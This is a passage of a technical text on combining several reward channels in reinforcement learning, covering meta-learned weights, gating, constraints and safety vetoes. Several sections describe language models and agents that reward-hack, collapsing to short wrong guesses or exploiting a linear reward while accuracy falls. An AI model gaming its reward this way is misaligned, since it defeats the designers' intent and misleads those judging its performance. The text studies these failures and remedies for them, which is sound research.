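This takes two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, with the weights held still. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the outer score. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, J1(θ) to JK(θ) for its expected channel scores and U(θ) for its score on the outer objective, the problem is

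outer loop: choose w to maximise U(θ*(w))

inner loop: θ*(w) is the θ that maximises w1·J1(θ) + … + wK·JK(θ)

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. The weights affect U only through the policy that the inner loop produces, so in principle evaluating each new set of weights requires a complete training run.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea began with the difference between animals' drives and the reproductive success that evolution selects for. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward a learner should have if a separate fitness function scores its whole life.

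Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps at which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing directly to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each with its own values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was, so it penalised thirst even though thirst wasn't part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too. Some reward functions kept the agent from thirst far more of the time but left it with low fitness.

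Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attributed such results to the learner's limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three corridors. It couldn't see a worm from a distance, and it didn't remember where it had searched. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 9 worms per million steps, compared with the 6,000 it would have found by moving at random. The best weights that Sorg and colleagues found were 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird hadn't tried recently in the same place. With these weights, it ate 74,500. A bird that could keep track of its search ate 115,300 when rewarded only for eating.

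In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Changing the reward helped at intermediate limits but made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm.

The best weights for training can differ from the weights that describe what the designer wants, because they also make up for the learner's weaknesses. For example, a program may meta-learn a low comfort weight for the physiotherapy coach because the coach learns to keep the patient comfortable more easily than it learns its other goals, even if the patient cares a lot about comfort.

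Sorg's 2011 dissertation is titled *The Optimal Reward Problem*, the usual name for this search. The early experiments simulated one candidate reward after another. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, replaced these simulations with a method that improves the reward step by step while the agent runs.

### The gradient through the inner optimum

To improve the weights step by step, a program needs to know how a small change in each weight would affect the outer score. The implicit function theorem gives the answer without a new training run. At the inner optimum, no small change to the policy can raise the weighted sum, so its gradient is zero:

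w1·∇J1(θ*) + … + wK·∇JK(θ*) = 0

If weight k changes slightly, the optimal policy must move so that this equation still holds. Differentiating it with respect to w_k gives

∇J_k(θ*) + H·(dθ*/dw_k) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted sum, which describes how sharply the sum curves around its peak. Solving for dθ*/dw_k and applying the chain rule gives

dU/dw_k = −∇U(θ*)·H⁻¹·∇J_k(θ*)

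The curvature is negative at a peak, which cancels the minus sign. Ignoring the curvature, a channel's weight rises if improving that channel would also improve the outer objective. By contrast, the progress-based rule of Lu and colleagues compares each channel's gradient only with the other channels' gradients.

The formula fails for the coach as it stands. The coach switches from Push to Soothe at a comfort weight of 0.5, where the two behaviours tie. Anywhere else, a small change in the weight changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that the inner problem have a single best policy or that all its best policies have the same outer score. If the outer objective is completed exercises, the tie violates this condition because Push scores 1.0 and Soothe 0.2.

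A common solution is to add a bonus for randomness, called entropy, to the inner objective. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, use it to guarantee a single best policy in a related problem, where one agent shapes the environment in which another learns. Suppose the coach can only push or soothe, and let β be the size of the bonus. The best probability of soothing is then

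p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.6w − 0.8)/β))

where 1.6w − 0.8 is the difference between the rewards for Soothe and Push. With β = 0.1, the coach soothes 50% of the time at w = 0.5 and 83% of the time at w = 0.6. The implicit function theorem gives

dp/dw = 1.6·p·(1 − p)/β

which is 4 at w = 0.5, so raising the weight by 0.01 makes the coach soothe about four percentage points more often.

With a small bonus (β = 0.01), the slope is 40 at w = 0.5 but only about 0.00002 at w = 0.6, so the outer loop changes w either hugely or hardly at all. Kusaka and colleagues observed exploding gradients, and sharp reward landscapes trapped some runs in poor solutions.

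### What programs approximate, and the cost

A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store or invert. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a Neumann series. For the coach at w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the curvature with respect to p is −0.4, and the program needs 1/0.4 = 2.5. The series is

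1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 2.5

and its first three terms add up to 1.96, which is 22% too small. With many parameters, each further term needs the product of the Hessian and a vector. Standard software can compute this without building the matrix, so time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

The method, BARFI, still assumes that the inner loop has converged and that the Hessian is invertible. Gupta and colleagues reduce the computation needed for convergence by starting each inner run from the previous policy. They also tried recording every inner update and differentiating through the whole sequence, but this required more memory and computation with each update.

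Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, don't wait for convergence. They offer three approximations:

- The cheapest gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to them.
- A second differentiates through the latest policy update and treats the policy before it as a constant.
- The third also carries forward the effects of earlier updates, for which it tracks how every policy parameter depends on every parameter of the weights.

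Gupta and colleagues object that looking only one or a few updates ahead may not show where the inner loop will end up. If more comfort makes a patient cooperative today but leaves him weaker in a month, a program that looks only a short way ahead could raise the comfort weight because of the early cooperation and miss the later weakness.

The speed at which the weights change also matters, because the policy is learning from a reward that changes with them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved.

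### Tests with bad heuristics

Hu and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, study shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that a designer adds to guide learning when the true reward is rare. A designer can be wrong about what will help, so both groups tested their methods with deliberately harmful shaping rewards.

Hu and colleagues keep the true reward unchanged and multiply the shaping reward by a learned weight, which can vary with the situation and the action. In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 if the pole fell, and the harmful shaping reward was −0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's tilt. Agents that simply added the two rewards did badly throughout training. The adaptive method learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a reward. With continuous actions, two of the method's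 three approximations reached about 180 steps, close to what the agent achieved on the true reward alone. The one that needs the least computation reached 130.

They then trained new policies with the learned weights from the start. These policies learned faster and performed better in the end than policies trained on the true reward alone, so the negative weights had made the bad heuristic useful.

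A single weight was enough for this, and the agent learned faster and better with it than with weights that varied with the situation. Varying weights worked better only when the heuristic helped while the pole leaned right and hurt while it leaned left.

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with a plain sum on a longer version of the pole task and a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Higher scores are better.

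| Task | Heuristic rewards | Plain sum | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Actions of a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| Pole | Actions of a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| Car | Actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Car | High speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

On the pole task, BARFI recovered almost all of the performance lost to the bad heuristic, but it slightly lowered the score with the good heuristic. On a grid where the agent earned 100 at the goal and 50 for entering the centre square, BARFI learned to penalise the centre, which kept the agent from circling there.

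The recovery may not be due to the weights alone. BARFI's reward has the form

R = φ1(s, a) + φ2(s)·(true reward) + φ3(s)·(heuristic reward)

where s is the situation and a the action. The functions φ2 and φ3 are context-dependent weights, but φ1 is a new reward that the outer loop can shape as it likes.

In all these tests, the researchers based the outer objective on the same true reward they used to judge the final policy. The results are good evidence that meta-learning can correct a bad channel when the outer objective is right, but they can't show what happens when it is wrong.

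### Calibrating weights on a few trusted scores

Outside a simulation, trusted scores are usually scarce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses a small set of them, called gold scores, to set the weights on several imperfect scoring models. The language model, which isn't retrained, writes several candidate answers, and each scoring model rates them. The program then picks one answer at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the weighted sum of the ratings.

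This makes the inner problem easy, because a formula gives the probabilities for any weights. The derivative of the average gold score with respect to one model's weight is the covariance between that model's ratings and the gold scores under the current probabilities. A scoring model therefore gains weight if it tends to rate the better candidates higher.

On multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues paired a model that answered 63.4% correctly with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could vary. They calibrated two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the level of guessing, its weight became negative. A higher score had become a sign that an answer was wrong, much like the harmful heuristic in the pole test.

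In a second experiment, four small language models all rated candidate answers to school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,119 test problems for each model that wrote the candidates.

| Model writing the answers | One answer | Equal weights | Best simple selection rule | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
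| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The simple rules picked either the answer that one model rated highest or the answer with the highest total rating. Calibration beat the best of these rules by at most 3.4 points, and not at all when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers. For Gemma's answers, the calibrated weights were 33.9 on Phi-3.5-mini, 10.2 on Qwen3, 2.6 on Qwen2 and almost zero on Gemma itself, so much of the gain came from relying on the strongest model. But someone without gold scores wouldn't know which simple rule to use.

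Calibration also needs a limit on the size of the weights, because the average gold score can keep rising as the weights grow towards infinity. Wang and colleagues can therefore subtract a penalty from this score, proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

Combining scoring models works best if they make different mistakes. In a simplified case that Wang and colleagues analyse, several equally good scorers choose between a right and a wrong answer. If each scorer alone is right 84% of the time, ten with independent errors are together right 99.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten are right only 91% of the time, and adding more scorers cannot raise this above 92%.

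Gold scores are easy to obtain in mathematics because one reference solution is enough to mark every candidate answer to a problem. With 200 candidates per problem, 200 reference solutions can mark 40,000 answers. A physiotherapy clinic has no such answer key and would have to assess every session separately. Wang and colleagues warn that their method could amplify undesirable behaviour if the calibration signal is misaligned.

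### Two outer objectives for one coach

The coach example shows the effect of such an error. Suppose one clinic uses completed exercises as the outer objective, and a second uses patients' end-of-session ratings, which average 0.9 after Soothe and 0.3 after Push. Each clinic starts with a comfort weight of 0.5 and β = 0.1, changes the weight by 0.05 times the gradient, and then retrains the coach. The table shows the comfort weight and, in brackets, how often the coach soothes.

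| Outer updates | Outer objective: exercises | Outer objective: ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 1 | 0.34 (7%) | 0.62 (87%) |
| 2 | 0.30 (4%) | 0.67 (94%) |
| 3 | 0.27 (3%) | 0.70 (96%) |

The first coach almost always pushes and the second almost always soothes, although they have the same channels, starting weights and algorithm. Each clinic's records show success. The average number of exercises, as a share of a full set, rises from 0.60 to 0.98, and the average rating from 0.60 to 0.88.

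Meta-learning corrects the weights only relative to the outer objective. If that objective rewards the wrong behaviour, the learned weights will too, and more accurate gradients or longer training will only bring the agent closer to that behaviour.

Meta-learning can even make a good reward worse. If a patient's own comfort weight is 0.6 and the designer sets it to 0.6, the coach starts with the correct weight. With completed exercises as the outer objective, three updates reduce that weight to 0.30. If the method allows negative weights, as Hu and colleagues' does, the same mechanism that helped in the pole task could reward the coach for causing discomfort, even though the comfort channel is accurate.

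### When a slow measurement is the better judge

Meta-learning can still be useful despite this argument, because the outer objective is only used to compare finished policies. It can therefore be rare, slow or hard to obtain, while a reward must indicate which actions were good often enough for the policy to learn. A sparse outer objective may also be more accurate than the reward used for training. Gupta and colleagues point out that designers often start with a simple reward that directly measures whether the agent completed the task, then add heuristics because that reward is too sparse to learn from.

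For the coach, the clinic could measure how high each patient can lift his arm after three months. One number per patient isn't enough to train the coach on what to say in the twelfth session, but it can help the clinic choose between two comfort weights. Suppose the results have a standard deviation of 20 degrees across patients, and the average is 10 degrees higher with one weight than with the other. A trial with about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would need 63 patients in each group, which is slow but feasible for one weight.

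The outer objective also only needs to be accurate for the policies that the weights can produce. If its score for each of these is within ε of the true value, the policy with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best of them. In the worst case, the score is ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one. With a single weight, the coach can only range from Push to Soothe, which leaves few opportunities to exploit a flaw in the outer objective.

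More flexible weights weaken this protection. Hu and colleagues' weights can differ for every situation and action, and BARFI's φ1 can be almost any reward. Skalse and Abate showed that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, so an outer loop with that much freedom could find a policy that exploits the outer objective. It would also need far more outer measurements than 126 patients can provide.

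The measurement must also include the patients who quit. Suppose half the patients quit under Push. After three months, those who stayed can lift their arms to 150 degrees, and those who quit can lift theirs only to 100. Under Soothe, everyone stays and reaches 130. If the clinic measures only the patients who stay, Push scores higher, with 150 degrees against 130. If it also measures those who quit, the average for Push drops to 125 and Soothe scores higher.

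Even with complete records, arm height reflects comfort only to the extent that comfort helps the shoulder. The outer loop would reward comfort for the same reason that the best reward in Singh and colleagues' experiment penalised thirst, because neglecting either one interferes with another goal. A patient who would accept a slower recovery for less pain would still get a coach that pushes him too hard.

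## Gates, thresholds and constraints in place of weights

The methods in the last three sections change the weights but mostly still add the rewards together. A sum gives credit for success on one reward channel even when the response fails on another. If that credit causes the problem, better weights may only reduce it, not remove it. Other rules give credit for one channel only when another succeeds, use only the worst score, or set a limit on a channel.

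Li and colleagues, whose brevity experiment reduced a model to nine-token guesses, analysed why this happens and proposed Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). TAG counts the secondary rewards only if the response succeeds on the main one.

### A model with two channels

Their analysis uses a small model of training on a single prompt. The primary channel might reward a correct answer and the auxiliary channel a short one, and each pays 0 or 1. The policy chooses among a short guess, a worked solution and a useless response that earns nothing. Two probabilities, η and ρ, determine what the other responses earn:

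- A guess earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise only the brevity reward.
- A worked solution earns both with probability η, only the correctness reward with probability (1 − η)·ρ, and otherwise nothing.

A guess therefore always receives at least the brevity reward, while a worked solution sometimes receives nothing. The table shows the rewards that four rules give when η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. With these values, worked solutions are correct 91% of the time and guesses 10% of the time.

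| Rule | Short, wrong | Long, correct | Short, correct | Average for a guess | Average for a worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.829 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TAG | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

With equal weights, the guess earns more on average. The gap between the two averages is

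(1 − η)·(1 − ρ)·(reward for one success − reward for none)

so the guess has the advantage unless η or ρ equals 1.

Theorem 1 extends this to every rule that is symmetric (treats the channels alike), rewards one success more than none, and never gives a lower reward when a channel improves. Li and colleagues prove that under these rules, GRPO's average updates push the probability of a guess towards 1 from any starting point. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% worked solutions and 5% guesses. Worked solutions first become more common, but guesses then replace them and make up 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates.

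The theorem assumes unlimited training and ignores the randomness of individual updates. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the takeover takes about a million updates when the policy starts out rarely guessing, but the language models in the study trained for only 500 steps.

Whether guessing is a mistake depends on how much people value correctness relative to brevity. If they value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, then under Li and colleagues' formula guessing is a mistake only when ρ is above 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. With those values, a quick guess is the better choice on a problem the model almost never solves.

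### Why a smaller weight may not help

Theorem 1 doesn't cover weights of 0.9 and 0.1 because they aren't symmetric. With these weights, the worked solution ranks well above the guess in the table. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the model selects the worked solution whenever the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is less than ρ.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels the weight on brevity when a group has no correct answers. Li and colleagues calculated that, in groups of eight with ρ at 0.2 or lower, the guess prevailed over worked solutions even with an auxiliary weight a thousandth as large as the primary one, and even when they made up 85% of the initial responses.

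We can use their trained models to distinguish a reward that ranks policies wrongly from one that GRPO fails to maximise. The next table shows two versions of the sum for three versions of Qwen3-4B, calculated from the share of answers that are correct and the share that are under 200 tokens.

| Model | Correct | Short | Reward with equal weights | Reward with 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness alone | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
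| Trained with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Trained with TAG | 43.8% | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, the model that only guesses has the highest reward of the three, so the sum ranks them badly. That model has the lowest reward by a wide margin when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The reward with those weights was reasonable, but training on it with GRPO produced a model that scored poorly on it.

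This narrows what the experiments show about weighted sums. Li and colleagues also trained models without the division, but only with equal weights, and those models collapsed too. Their analysis suggests that unequal weights without the division would protect all but the hardest problems, but they didn't test that combination.

### How the gate works

For a main channel r and auxiliary channels r1 to rK, the TAG reward is

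R = r·(1 + λ1·r1 + … + λK·rK) / (1 + λ1 + … + λK)

where each λ sets the size of a bonus. With one auxiliary channel and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1.

By Theorem 2, GRPO's average updates now converge to the worked solution from any starting point, for every positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A short wrong answer earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. If a group contains no correct answers, all its rewards are 0 and the group doesn't change the model.

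Li and colleagues compared the gate with other rules on mathematics problems, using the reward for answers under 200 tokens and the flawed reward for negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Brevity, Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B |
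|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| TAG | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

The 0.9 and 0.1 weights protected the larger model from the flawed reward but not the smaller one, so a designer who tested them only on Qwen3-4B would have wrongly assumed that the result held for both models.

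In the brevity setting, TAG kept most of the accuracy and made Qwen3-4B's answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did. The share of answers that were both correct and short rose from 11.8% to 33.2%. But TAG also raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that were short and wrong to 39%, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone, even though it gives such answers no reward. Perhaps the model learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve and then did the same on those it couldn't.

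The results were similar for programming. When the auxiliary channel rewarded fast programs, equal weights reduced Qwen3-4B's success rate from 59.3% to 35.0%, while TAG kept it at 59.5% and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. When the channel rewarded programs that stopped within 3 milliseconds, which no correct solution could do, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the problems under equal weights and 33.5% of them under TAG.

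The gate had a smaller advantage in some other models. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on correctness alone, solved 76.6% of an easier set of problems on a single attempt. In the brevity setting, its accuracy fell to 62.7% with TAG and stayed above 60% with the Lagrange multiplier. Llama could still reason within the length limit under some of the rules that ruined the Qwen models.

### Choosing the channel to trust

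The gate needs a main channel, and Li and colleagues propose a test for choosing one when nobody has. The test trains the model briefly on each channel alone, measures how far its responses drift from the original model's, and picks the channel that causes the least drift. They reason that a model exploiting a loophole starts producing text it would almost never have written before. The test picked correctness every time, and the auxiliary channels caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift.

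But low drift shows only that a behaviour was already common before training. In the two-channel model, if training on one channel makes one action certain, the drift is −ln(p), where p is that action's probability before training. Suppose the untrained physiotherapy coach soothes in 60% of sessions and pushes in 10%. Training on comfort then gives a drift of 0.5 and training on exercises gives 2.3, so the test would make comfort the main channel, even in a clinic whose priority is exercise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what people want.

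For the coach, the choice of main channel matters more than λ. With λ = 1 and exercises as the main channel, Push earns 0.60, Pace 0.43 and Soothe 0.20. With comfort as the main channel, Push and Soothe trade places. Pace earns the most only if λ is above about 4.4, when the reward is close to the product of the two scores. Theorem 2 holds for every positive λ because its channels are either 0 or 1, and it doesn't apply to graded scores like these.

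TAG also assumes that one objective deserves priority. Li and colleagues leave cases with several main objectives, or none, to future work. Their comparison doesn't include weights that follow progress, such as AMRP's, so it doesn't show that those would fail. A fixed or adaptive weight on brevity cancels in a group without correct answers, but a method that raises the weight on correctness early enough might keep such groups rare.

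Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem in a search agent trained on one or a few graphics processors. The agent learned to exploit a linear reward with five components. In one of the book's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma replaced the plain sum with a gate on correctness. The gate uses the Swish function, x/(1 + exp(−x)), which is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for large x, so it opens gradually. Verma also found that rewarding only the match with the reference answer led to a collapse that the multi-part reward avoided. These are one practitioner's runs, but they suggest that removing the secondary rewards isn't always safe.

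### The worst score

A minimum rule, which sets the reward to the lowest channel score, selects Pace. It suits objectives that are each indispensable, but the scores must be comparable across channels. If the software recorded comfort from 0 to 10 and exercises from 0 to 1, the minimum would be 1.0 for Push and 0.55 for Pace, so the coach would choose Push.

The minimum also did badly in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, although it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. It gives none for a long correct answer either, so a model that has learned to solve a problem at length gets no reward until it can do so in under 200 tokens. In the two-channel model, the minimum gives a guess and a worked solution the same average reward, and whichever is more common at the start displaces the other.

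Qwen3-4B gave correct short answers 20.5% of the time when trained with the minimum as its reward, and 33.2% of the time with TAG. The minimum rewards only correct short answers, so TAG was better even at producing the answers that the minimum rewards. TAG gave half the reward for a correct long answer, which the model could then learn to shorten.

A soft-maximin rule replaces the minimum with a smooth version that still gives some credit for the better score. A common form for two channels is

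R = −(1/k)·ln((exp(−k·r1) + exp(−k·r2))/2)

where k sets how much the lower score dominates. When k is close to 0, R is close to the average of the scores, and when k is very large, it is close to the minimum.

| Behaviour | Comfort, exercises | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or Soothe | 0.2 and 1.0, in either order | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Pace | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
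| Pace with more exercise | 0.55, 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Pace beats Push and Soothe once k is above about 0.63. The last row shows the benefit of the softer rule, since the minimum gives the coach no reason to add exercise when comfort is the lower score. But someone still has to choose k, which sets how much extra exercise makes up for a loss of comfort when the scores are unequal.

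Softening also brings back the weakness that Theorem 1 describes. When each channel's reward is 0 or 1, a soft minimum is symmetric and gives a higher reward for one success than for none, so the theorem applies to it. Li and colleagues tested another smooth version of "both must succeed", which passes each score through an S-shaped function and adds the logarithms of the results. With 0-or-1 rewards, this version produces exactly the same advantages as a plain sum, and the models collapsed in the same way.

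### Strict priority

No single reward based on the current state and action can rank policies by strict priority (lexicographic order), but an algorithm can do so by keeping the reward signals separate and comparing them in order of priority.

Exact ties are rare with graded scores, so a practical version needs a tolerance. Suppose the clinic puts comfort first and treats any behaviour within 0.5 of the best comfort score as good enough. Soothe scores 1.0 and Pace 0.55, so both qualify, and the coach paces because that gets more exercise done. With a tolerance of 0.1, only Soothe qualifies, and with 0.9 the coach pushes. The clinic has to choose both the order and the tolerance, and for these three behaviours the tolerance has as much influence as a weight would.

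A strict priority order can reward wrong answers for being short, just as a small weight on brevity can. If correctness comes first and brevity breaks ties, a short wrong answer ranks above a long wrong one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 rank individual answers in the same order, and when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO trains only on brevity. TAG also puts correctness first, but it uses brevity only to choose among correct answers.

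### A constraint is an adaptive weight

People often find it easier to state a limit than a weight. A clinic might want as much exercise as possible while average comfort stays at 0.5 or above. The usual method adds the limited channel to the reward with a weight ν, called a Lagrange multiplier:

R = exercises + ν·comfort

After each round of training, the program adjusts the multiplier by

new ν = max(0, ν + α·(0.5 − average comfort))

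where α sets the step size. The weight on comfort rises while patients are too uncomfortable and falls when there is comfort to spare.

Suppose the coach can only push or soothe, ν starts at 0.5, α is 0.4 and the coach learns the best behaviour for the current reward in every round. It pushes first, so average comfort is 0.2 and ν rises to 0.5 + 0.4·0.3 = 0.62. After four more rounds ν is 1.10. The two behaviours earn equal reward when ν is 1, so the coach now switches to soothing. Comfort rises to 1.0, ν drops to 0.90 and the coach pushes again.

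Over many rounds the coach soothes three times in eight, which gives average scores of exactly 0.5 for comfort and 0.7 for exercises. No other mixture of Push and Soothe that respects the limit achieves more exercise. But if the clinic stops training after any particular round, it gets a coach that always pushes or always soothes. Adding Pace wouldn't change this, because the coach maximises a weighted sum in every round and no weighted sum selects Pace. To get Pace, the clinic could use a gate that counts exercises only in sessions with a comfort score of at least 0.5. The reward would then be 0 for Push, 0.2 for Soothe and 0.55 for Pace.

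Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a multiplier to enforce a ceiling instead of a floor. They reconstruct the reward that a language model seems to have learned, split it into features, and identify the ones linked to reward hacking. Further training then limits the average reward from those features to a chosen level, typically 10–20% of its earlier value. The multiplier increases the penalty when hacking exceeds the ceiling and relaxes it afterwards. It can only regulate the features that their method has identified.

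Multipliers were first used to train language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgments. In 2024, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained RLHF for systems with several reward models. They had found that pushing a reward model's score past a certain point made the text worse, so they used multipliers to keep each score in the range where it was still informative. In the same year, Josef Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm with separate models and maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm.

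Later results show that it matters which channel has the limit. The Lagrange multiplier in Li and colleagues' comparison is an adaptation of Moskovitz and colleagues' method. It required at least half of the answers to satisfy the auxiliary channel, with the reward

R = correctness + ν·brevity

and ν starting at 0.5. Once the answers were nearly all short, ν fell by about 0.025 per step and reached 0 within about twenty steps. From then on the model trained on correctness alone, yet Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token guesses and solved 22.2% of the problems. The multiplier had removed the harmful incentive, but by then the model probably wrote too few worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce.

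This result is a reason to be cautious about any adaptive weight that reacts only after behaviour has changed. It is weaker evidence about constrained RLHF itself, because Li and colleagues set a minimum for brevity, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to stop scores from rising too far. A minimum for correctness or a maximum share of short answers might have worked better, but the study didn't test either of these, or Safe RLHF.

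### Gates and vetoes for safety

A limit on average harm allows some harmful responses if the rest are harmless enough. Designers who find this unacceptable can apply a rule to each response. Meta's Llama 2 (2023), for example, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score if the prompt was marked as potentially unsafe or if the safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. On an unmarked prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 therefore counted as 0.14 if its safety score was 0.14, and as 0.9 if its safety score was 0.16. This rule requires someone to choose the threshold and mark the prompts.

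*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to a language model agent that practises caring for people with dementia. The agent talks with a simulated patient who may, for example, insist he has already taken his medicine. A language model judge awards up to 8 points for progress on the care task, 8 for a respectful manner and 4 for the patient's final state. The agent also earns points when the patient becomes less distressed or resistant, and loses points when he becomes more so. A separate check flags serious safety violations.

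When Song and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO, they subtracted 5 points for a violation, so an unsafe conversation could outscore a safe one by earning at least 6 more points elsewhere. GDPO standardises the safety score separately, so the 5-point size of the penalty no longer matters. Standardising also makes the penalty weaker when violations are more common. If one of ten conversations contains a violation, its standardised safety score is −3, but if five do, each gets only −1. Song and colleagues argue that an unsafe conversation with a perfect task score could get a higher advantage than a safe one with a task score of 5, but they don't measure how often this happened.

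Their remedy is a veto, which acts on the advantage instead of the reward:

A = the usual advantage if there was no violation, and −16 if there was

The usual advantage combines each conversation's ranks on five channels. Each rank runs from −1 to 1, so the advantage always lies between −5 and 5, and no amount of success on the task can make up for a violation. The table shows the results on new scenarios, where quality is a language model's rating from 0 to 1.

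| Training | Care quality | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn-by-turn rewards, without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the gain in safety. Adding it to GDPO lowered care quality slightly, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more cautious agent, but it did not lower care quality in the full method. The comparison with GRPO is less clear because the baselines used a penalty of 5 and the full method used 16, and a larger penalty might have made GRPO safer too. All the patients were simulated, and even with the veto, about 42 of every 2,000 test conversations contained a violation.

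With a veto, people don't have to weigh safety against care, but they still have to define a violation. Song and colleagues list four kinds: agreeing with a dangerous plan, proposing a dangerous action, permitting one, and coercing a patient who is already distressed. Their agent is allowed to tell a compassionate lie to calm someone down, an accepted technique in dementia care. But if a patient calls his prescribed medicine poison and the agent agrees, the conversation counts as a violation, even if agreeing calms him.

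## Objectives that no channel measures

Weights, gates and vetoes all act on things that somebody has chosen to measure, which doesn't include the physiotherapy patient's wish to exercise alone at home. In general, the true objective may be a weighted sum of the channels plus a remainder, m, which stands for the value of everything that no channel measures:

true value = v1·r1 + … + vK·rK + m

Subtracting the reward R = w1·r1 + … + wK·rK from this gives

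true value − R = (v1 − w1)·r1 + … + (vK − wK)·rK + m

Changing the weights changes every term on the right except m. If the designer finds the perfect weights, so that w equals v, the difference between the true value and the reward is m.

### When the remainder is harmless

Suppose the weights equal v and training finds the policy with the highest reward. No other policy has a higher weighted total on the channels, so any better policy must have a higher m, and the loss is at most the difference in m between the two. If m is the same for every policy the system could learn, nothing is lost. For example, a patient may care about the clinic's opening hours, but the coach can't change them.

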